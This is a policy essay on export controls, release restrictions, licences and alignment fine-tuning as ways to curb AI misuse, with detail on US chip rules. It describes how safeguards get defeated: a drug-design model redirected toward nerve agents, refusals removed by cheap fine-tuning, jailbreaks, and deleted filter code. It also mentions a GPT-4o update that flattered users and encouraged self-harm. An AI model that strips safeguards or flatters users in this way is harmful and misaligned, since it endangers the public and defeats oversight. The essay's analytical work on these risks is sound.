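# Structural and technical methods for preventing harmful uses of AI models: export controls, release restrictions, licences and alignment fine-tuning

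## Dual-use models and the four tools for limiting harm

Many machine learning models are dual use, meaning that the same model can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, software that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but someone else could use it to find poisons. Governments and developers have four main tools for limiting harmful uses. Export controls limit which chips and software may leave a country. Release restrictions limit who can obtain or use a model. Licences attach legal conditions to a model. Alignment fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests.

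### A drug-discovery program run in reverse

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse its kind of software. To find out, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tried misusing the software themselves. They published the result with two co-authors in 2022.

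Their program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and uses other models to score them. As Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a molecule ordinarily gains points for predicted activity against a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. The team changed the scoring to reward toxicity as well, and steered the search toward compounds like VX, a nerve agent that is lethal at a few milligrams. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the chosen threshold. They included VX, other known chemical warfare agents, and new molecules that the scoring models rated as more toxic than the known ones. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the run required a bit of programming, open data and a 2015 Mac, and nobody had given the program the exact structure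 of VX.

The team never made or tested any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures are predictions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation based on this evidence could be premature. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, interprets the finding more narrowly, and probably correctly. It says the test showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, and that this is the hazard, whatever the 40,000 molecules would do in a body.

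The danger of the redirection depends on what else a poisoner needs. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* lists specialised equipment, regulated reagents and hands-on skill as the present limits, and adds that newer models are weakening these limits. Expert advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise concluded that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. They paid particular attention to automated laboratories, which users can operate remotely and with less know-how.

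Dual-use models are hard to regulate because the same ability can have both helpful and harmful uses. The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same molecular target as VX, because such compounds can help treat Alzheimer's disease. It is hard to see how anyone could have removed the program's dangerous ability without damaging this research. The same problem arises in computer security, where a model that finds software flaws is useful both to engineers who patch them and to intruders who exploit them.

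### Models, weights and access

MegaSyn does one job, but most of the policy debate concerns foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) counts a huge collection of web text as broad data, but not a set of weather records, and gives a model that only generates music as an example of one with a much narrower range of uses. The same paper concedes that the definition may be too vague for regulators, which is a problem because a rule has to specify the models it covers.

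A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are called the model's weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on the training examples. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. After training, the weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run, duplicate or alter the model, so much of the debate about the four tools is about who holds a copy.

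Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and it costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. A developer uses alignment fine-tuning to make a raw model helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Someone who dislikes the refusals can use the same procedure, with examples of compliance instead, to weaken or remove them.

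An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider, and people use it remotely through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access. The first four are models that outsiders cannot use at all, models available only inside a particular app, models with an API, and models that customers can also fine-tune through the API. The other three range from downloadable weights to the release of weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. A model can therefore be open-weight without being open source. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models but kept back the training code and attached restrictive conditions.

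Fine-tuning access to hosted models deserves more attention than it usually gets. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson described how he and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted gpt-3.5-turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat on harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to override many of the safety features, which cost about 20 cents on OpenAI's service. The effort was similar for both models. Henderson concluded that letting customers fine-tune a hosted model brings its risks nearer to those of an open one. The models are old, but the point about access holds, because a developer can keep a model's weights secret and still sell the ability to change them. A host can at least inspect the training data that customers send, or withdraw the service.

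No such correction is possible with a published file. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but other people will have kept theirs. But open weights also have benefits that hosted models cannot fully match. Bengio and colleagues note that they help groups that could never afford to train a leading model, allow adaptations for minority languages, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model for flaws much more freely.

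### From chips to output

There are several stages between making the chips and using the model. Some of the four tools apply at only one stage, and others at two or more. Several apply to the decision about whether to release the model's weights.

Export controls on chips act before any model exists. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and most compute-intensive phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Hardware on that scale is expensive and hard to hide, which makes it an obvious place for a government to intervene. However, export controls can only prevent harms that need a lot of computing power. MegaSyn ran for six hours on an old Mac, which is too little computing power for any conceivable limit to cover.

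In the next stage, training, the developer collects and filters data, trains a base model on it, and refines that model. Alignment fine-tuning, which is part of this stage, alters the weights so that the finished model tends to refuse certain requests. Data filtering acts earlier, by keeping dangerous material away from the model.

Once a model is trained, its developer may keep the weights private, share them with selected researchers or publish them. Release restrictions apply mainly at this stage, and a developer who publishes the weights can attach a use licence. Governments can also act then, by applying export controls to the weights or requiring official permission before release.

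If the model stays on a server, the provider can next control who uses it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe how a provider could verify customers' identities, check them against lists of known scammers or of foreign parties under US trade restrictions, and cut off those who break the rules. Ekins and Urbina proposed similar controls for their own field, with a waiting list that requires users to prove their credentials and an API that caps the number of molecules each person may generate.

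In the last stage, output, the model answers or refuses the user's request, depending partly on its earlier alignment fine-tuning. A provider can add safety classifiers, which are separate models that check the request or the answer and block what looks harmful. Users cannot alter these classifiers on a hosted model, but they can remove them from an open-weight model running on their own computer. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

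None of the four tools controls the physical steps needed to turn a model's output into a weapon and use it. A designed toxin is harmless until someone makes and spreads it. Anderljung and Hazell observe that much of the export control regime connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention focuses on prohibited chemicals and their ingredients, and largely does not restrict information about them. Such controls would still make it harder to turn a list of 40,000 molecules into a weapon, even if the software circulated freely.

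### The 2023 review

Henderson, Eric Mitchell, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Chelsea Finn compared the available tools in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). A public foundation model reduces the data and expertise needed to build something new, for harmful projects as much as for good ones. The researchers therefore judged a safeguard by how much it increases the resources that harmful projects need without increasing them for good ones.

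Safeguards can be structural or technical. A structural method is a rule or arrangement that limits who can obtain or use a model, or attaches legal consequences to misuse. It depends on customs officers, cloud companies, courts and the developer's own security staff doing their jobs. A technical method makes harmful use harder by changing the model or filtering its inputs or outputs. If the method is built into the weights, it stays with every copy of the model, but it depends on nobody being able to remove it with further training.

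The review's table of approaches and challenges has four rows, three of them structural. In the terms used above they come to this:

| Approach | Kind | How it limits harm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Structural | Keep chips, software or models from reaching certain countries or buyers | Weights already in public hands, and misuse by people the controls do not cover |
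| Release restrictions | Structural | Keep the weights private, or give access only to chosen users | Leaks, and comparable models that someone else releases; honest users lose access too |
| Licences | Structural | Forbid listed uses by contract | Users who ignore the contract and whom nobody can identify or sue |
| Alignment fine-tuning | Technical | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove the refusals |

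The word "licence" has two meanings in this field. A use licence, the kind in the table's third row, is a contract that comes with a model and prohibits certain uses. It relies on enforcement after the model is released. A government licence is official permission that a company must have before it builds, releases or exports a model or a chip. Government licences fall under the table's first row, because export controls commonly require a permit for each sale.

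Henderson and colleagues concluded from the four gaps that no single tool suffices, because weights eventually become available. Once they do, the structural methods offer little protection, since export controls and release restrictions can no longer prevent access and the licence binds only people willing to obey it. The technical method, alignment fine-tuning, can then be undone with a modest amount of further fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues therefore looked for safeguards that persist in the weights, and proposed a training method meant to survive fine-tuning and to be used alongside the other tools.

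The premise looks too strong if it means that every secret file will get out. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. But the argument also holds if somebody publishes a model about as good as the secret one, which happens regularly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones. Restricting a particular model therefore delays access to its capabilities, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders manage to do in that time. A few months may be plenty for a software flaw that engineers can patch in weeks, but may be worth much less for a chemical with no antidote.

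Henderson and colleagues wrote the review in 2022 and 2023, and finished it after the weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked. Its conclusions therefore rest on a short record, to which the laws, models and experiments of 2025 and 2026 have added considerably. The technical methods in particular now need more than a single table row. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the safeguards for open-weight models alone into five stages: curating the training data, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after release.

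## How to compare the tools

Export controls, release restrictions, licences and alignment fine-tuning act at different stages and bind different people. To compare them, one can put the same six questions to each:

1. What does the tool act on?
2. Who must comply with it?
3. Which actors does it stop: a careless user, a lone criminal, an organised group, a state?
4. Does it still work once the weights are public?
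5. Can anyone correct it after the model's release?
6. What does it cost legitimate users?

### Putting the questions to work

A tool can act on chips, training data, weights, accounts, answers or laboratory supplies, and its target is usually a proxy for the harm. The best-known proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that US officials adopted it because they could count it, and then came to treat it as a measure of danger. They point to the Ukrainian military, which runs models with only millions of weights on processors roughly fourteen times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip. No threshold written for chatbots would cover these systems. This is a good objection to using compute as a general measure of military risk, but it is weaker where the concern is expert advice across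 biology or hacking, which has mostly come from large models.

Most of these tools rely on compliance by someone other than the person who intends harm. Chip sellers carry out export controls, and developers carry out release restrictions and alignment fine-tuning. A use licence, by contrast, depends on the user whose conduct it restricts. Someone also has to check compliance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify the training-compute figures that developers report. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), legal liability gives commercial firms a reason to take care but does not address non-commercial misuse.

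The four kinds of actor differ in skill, money, time and organisation. A careless user asks for something harmful on impulse and gives up if the model refuses. A lone criminal has a plan and some weeks to carry it out. An organised group can divide the work and hire specialists, and a state can also steal weights or train its own model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how the safety policies of twelve leading developers describe attackers. One developer, Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several described nobody. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had largely published nothing of the kind, although they cannot withdraw a model after release. A test result means little unless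 readers know which attacker the testers had in mind. For example, giving a model a hundred attempts at a task represents a more patient and better-funded attacker than giving it five.

Whether a tool still works after the weights are published is a separate question from whether anyone can correct it later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that the company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Every copy of that model includes the safeguards trained into it, along with any mistakes in them, and OpenAI cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

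Almost every tool that prevents misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and calculate it by multiplying two ratios: the total harm of misuse to the total value of legitimate use, and the share of misuse the tool removes to the share of legitimate use it removes. In a hypothetical example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The filter is worth having only if preventing one harmful answer is worth more than losing about 105 harmless ones, which is clearly true when the harmful answers are about nerve agents but not when they are rude jokes.

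A count of blocked requests leaves out a tool's drawbacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions, includes the loss of privacy when users must send their prompts to a provider, and the exclusion of people who cannot pay or do not qualify for access.

### Marginal risk

A tool's effect depends on what people could do anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for open-weight models, defining a model's marginal risk as the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other available models or without AI. To estimate it, a researcher names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions.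 Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

They worked through two cases and reached very different conclusions. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had long allowed such fakes, but a fine-tuned open model let people with no skill produce them, often on a phone or laptop, and nobody could withdraw the models. In judging the risk from software flaws, they explicitly assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks doubtful, because Zhang notes that Anthropic has since kept a model, Mythos,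 from public release over cybersecurity concerns.

Researchers can measure part of the marginal risk directly, by giving a model to one group of people and not to another. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. Answering questions accurately doesn't show that someone could grow a virus, but the early results no longer describe what current models add to a novice's knowledge.

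Those trials compared people who had AI with people who did not. Comparing a model with other models can lead to the opposite conclusion. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, rival open-weight models did about as well on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so by that comparison the release added little. But the best models also came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts, which is a lot of help for a beginner compared with having no AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which comparison they use. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) noted that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

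The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. Critics object mainly to comparisons with rivals. If each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can climb without anyone having decided to accept it. For example, if every release added 5 per cent to the existing risk, fifteen releases would double it.

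*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen company safety policies compare the company's risk with that of its competitors, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues object that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a company can make any increase in risk look small by dividing it into smaller steps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)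 considers such comparisons especially dangerous for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw the weights if the accumulated risk turns out to be too high.

These are good objections to treating a small marginal risk as permission to release, but much weaker objections to measuring marginal risk. A government considering a restriction still has to know how much harm the restriction would prevent, which is a marginal quantity. It also needs to track the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline, which AI developers lack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Kapoor and colleagues never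 offered their framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover unforeseen threats.

### The cheapest route

An attacker who can get the same help in several ways will normally choose the cheapest. For example, someone who wants expert guidance that a chatbot would refuse to give could jailbreak a hosted model by finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards, download an open-weight model of similar ability and train away its refusals, or hire a corrupt specialist. All the figures below are illustrative and include the monetary value of the attacker's time as well as purchases.

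| Situation | Jailbreak a hosted model | Strip an open-weight model | Hire a specialist | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $1,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Hosted model gets better classifiers | $10,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Open-weight refusals also become harder to remove | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The better classifiers make a jailbreak $9,000 more expensive but add only $3,000 to the attacker's costs, because the attacker switches to the open-weight model. The attacker pays the lowest of the three prices, so raising one of them helps only until it passes the next cheapest. The rest of the classifiers' effect appears in the last row, where the open-weight route is more expensive too. That row makes the demanding assumption that no older open-weight model of the same ability is still in circulation. Henderson and colleagues noted the same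 weakness in release restrictions, which one comparable open model can undo.

The argument fits some attackers better than others. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which one company's weaker safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged, and the same conditions limit the argument here. Attackers must know about the alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to. A careless user may know only one chatbot and not know how to fine-tune a model, so a refusal can be enough to stop them. Commey's model accordingly allows safeguards to deter opportunists even when a sophisticated adversary can remove them.

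Commey applies similar reasoning to time. An actor denied access to a model may eventually get a substitute by theft, from a rival's release or through an intermediary, and the wait ends with whichever comes first. Suppose that theft and a rival's release are equally likely to happen at any moment and would each take a year on average. The average wait for the first of them is then six months. Preventing theft altogether lengthens the average wait to a year, and spending more on security can't lengthen it further.

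The same restriction also delays defenders, possibly for longer. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and that defenders need 1.43. With those figures, a sophisticated adversary has a 39 per cent chance of still being without one after a year, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Opportunists have hardly any other routes, so public release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. The rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies that Commey compares comes out best for some of the values tried. Because the delay differs between kinds of actor, it is useful to estimate it separately for each.

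### Several barriers at once

No single tool is enough, so the usual advice is to combine several, an approach called defence in depth. The benefit can be very large, but it depends on how the tools fail.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a hosted model has three barriers: its own trained refusals, a classifier, and staff who close suspicious accounts. Each fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, attacks. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that someone has stolen and published the weights by the time of the attack. The attacker can then train away the refusals and run the model without the classifier, and there is no account to close. The overall chance of failure rises elevenfold to 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001), or about 1.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the theft.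 Adding a fourth barrier of the same quality on the server would reduce the total only to about 1.0 per cent, whereas halving the chance of theft would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent.

Ten barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together (Dung and Mai, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025). After comparing seven alignment techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. A common origin is one likely reason. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the errors of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, and a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A developer who builds a classifier from the same model that it guards may therefore get less protection than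 an independent second barrier would provide.

Even without a theft, one in a thousand understates the risk, because attackers can try again. A thousand independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who can tell which barrier caused the refusal could defeat them one at a time, which would take about thirty attempts on average if a trick that worked once kept working. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers have made their safeguards more robust. Closing accounts is valuable partly because it limits the number of attempts.

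### Hard cases for the structural and technical distinction

In the theft example, one security failure disabled two technical methods, a classifier and a set of trained refusals. The boundary between structural and technical methods is less clear than their definitions suggest. For any safeguard, it helps to ask what protection would remain if a stranger had the model's file on their own computer.

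A classifier that runs only on a hosted model works only while the provider controls the server and the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* therefore leaves output filters out of its catalogue of safeguards for open-weight models. Henderson and colleagues count such filters as technical methods but add that they are more effective when the developer also restricts access. Trained refusals also depend on control of the weights, but to a lesser degree. They still deter a casual user who has the weights, but not someone prepared to retrain the model.

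Identity checks are a structural method, even though software reads the passport and compares the photograph, because the checks enforce a rule about who may use the model and leave its behaviour unchanged. They can also fail when the software works perfectly. Ansari describes this problem for rented computing power, where a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others, or across several countries.

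Filtering training data is the most clearly technical of the four cases. If a model never learned something dangerous, the developer does not have to control who holds the model file. However, someone with the missing material can try to train it back in, and filtering has worked much better for some models than for others. Whether developers filter at all is a structural question, because nobody has to. A developer who sees no reason to bear the cost will publish an unfiltered model, and attackers can use that one instead. Only a structural method, either a legal duty or an agreement among developers, would change this.

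Controls built into chips are the hardest to classify as structural or technical. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a processor, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. Each block would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and the chip would need a new licence to continue. Although the mechanism is pure engineering, it limits who may compute and how much, rather than altering a model or filtering its answers, so it is a structural method enforced by hardware. It would also depend on a chip maker to build it, an authority to issue the licences, and inspectors to notice tampering.

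Export controls are a structural method that needs technical help. They depend on officials knowing where a chip went after its sale and who is using it, and Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to find out. Controls built into the chips could provide some of this information, but not soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need between eighteen months and four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. Until then, export authorities have to rely on paperwork, inspections and the honesty of resellers.

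## Export controls on chips and computing power

Export controls on AI chips come mainly from the United States, where Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that developers want. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They require sellers to get a licence for certain chips, buyers and uses, which BIS can refuse.

### How a chip control works

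BIS first measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (in trillions per second) times the length in bits of the numbers involved. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations because it is a multiplication followed by an addition. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It gets the same score on 8-bit numbers because it processes them about twice as fast. A data-centre chip generally needs a licence at 4,800 TPP or above, or at a lower score if its performance is high relative to its area.

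TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though its larger and faster memory makes it better at running big models.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination and buyer. BIS's country group D:5 consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under US arms embargoes, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence for any buyer in about 45 countries. They also need one anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin requires a licence too.

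BIS then reviews the application under a policy set in advance. Under a presumption of denial, it nearly always rejects the application. Under a presumption of approval, it nearly always grants it, and case-by-case review leaves the decision to officials.

These controls depend on the exporter knowing who the customer is. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the duty by failing to ask obvious questions.

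### From October 2022 to January 2026

The first broad AI chip rule, from October 2022, put advanced chips and computers containing them on the control list, and required licences for goods going into Chinese supercomputers or chip factories (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). Whether a chip exceeded the limits depended on both its performance and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market to stay within the limits. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s for its V3 and R1 models (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

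BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by replacing the interconnect test with one based on performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip). It also extended licensing to 43 countries to keep middlemen from buying chips elsewhere and sending them on (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes both changes). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, to the controls. The purpose was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

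The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country, with exceptions for close allies and for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, as Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains, BIS warned that anyone anywhere who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US law, because Huawei had probably obtained them without the necessary licence.

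The United States loosened this policy in December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with the US government taking a 25 per cent fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving chips below 21,000 TPP, and below a limit on memory speed, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers, and an American laboratory must test samples before export. The change applies only to chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, which is odd if the aim is to keep computing power out of China.

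### Renting chips abroad

However, a Chinese company could rent time on chips that someone else had bought legally in another country. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely.

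BIS issued an interim final rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. It takes 758 of Nvidia's H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed that limit, or 334 of its newer B200s or 223 of its B300s. Sites that pool their resources over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between two buildings.

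Suppose a data centre in Poland has 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a company from Shenzhen. Those 800 chips amount to about 12.7 million TPP, so the next supplier to send the data centre advanced chips needs a licence. If it rents out 700, the total is about 11.1 million and this control does not apply. A smaller data centre can still fall under the 2023 rule, which BIS now interprets as covering any data centre where a company from a listed country uses more than half of the computing power. This interpretation also applies to past exports, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has told companies in breach of it to report themselves.

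The rule also applies to chips already in place. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer" of the chip, even if nobody moves it, and the data centre's operator then needs a licence. Operators that were already selling large amounts of computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that online shops use.

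Suppliers must now obtain a data centre's own records of who its clients are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide these records, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use. This extra paperwork helps with a problem that Ansari raised, that export controls assume someone can follow a chip's use after sale. Technical checks could also help. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers spread a job over several providers.

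The rule requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which a recipient passes chips on to a prohibited user. Buyers with a US parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing each transaction.

The rule covers only exported chips, so it does not reach Chinese companies that rent computing power inside the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote computing, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

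### Training, running and adapting a model

Chip controls mainly affect training because training a model takes far more arithmetic than anything people do with it afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. One H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would take about 500 years to do this. Fine-tuning the finished model on 10 million tokens needs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which the same chip could do in three hours.

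The other obstacle to using a large model is the memory it needs, which compression reduces. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation rounds each weight to 8 or 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
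| 175 billion (the size of GPT-3) | 350 GB | 87.5 GB | A desktop computer with 128 GB of memory |
| 2.8 trillion (the size of Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Eighteen H100s with 80 GB each |

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues noted that an open-source project had just run Meta's Llama models on a MacBook Pro. They also pointed out that adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user can train without changing the original model, further reduce the computing power needed for fine-tuning. They concluded that chip controls may make it harder to train new foundation models but do not necessarily restrict running or adapting existing ones.

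They added that even the largest models could run on ordinary hardware, which is no longer quite true. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as by far the largest open-weight model when it appeared in July 2026. It is too large for a laptop, but eighteen H100s fit in three standard servers, and the remote-access threshold would allow about forty such installations. A criminal group could rent one, and smaller models are enough for many purposes.

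Running a model for millions of people takes far more computing power than running it for a few, because each answer adds to the total. A government that wanted a model to read all its citizens' messages would need a very large number of chips. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of a harmful use even when they can't prevent it.

### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese training runs are smaller than American ones, as expected if the controls work. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported in October that no released Chinese model was estimated to have used 10²⁶ operations, and that the largest had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and is the largest known run. That is 25 times as much as the largest Chinese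 run, or about two years of growth, since training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year.

At the new threshold, 757 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would need just over two years to match the largest Chinese training run. This is enough computing power to do a great deal of fine-tuning and to train mid-sized models, but not to train a competitor to the leading ones.

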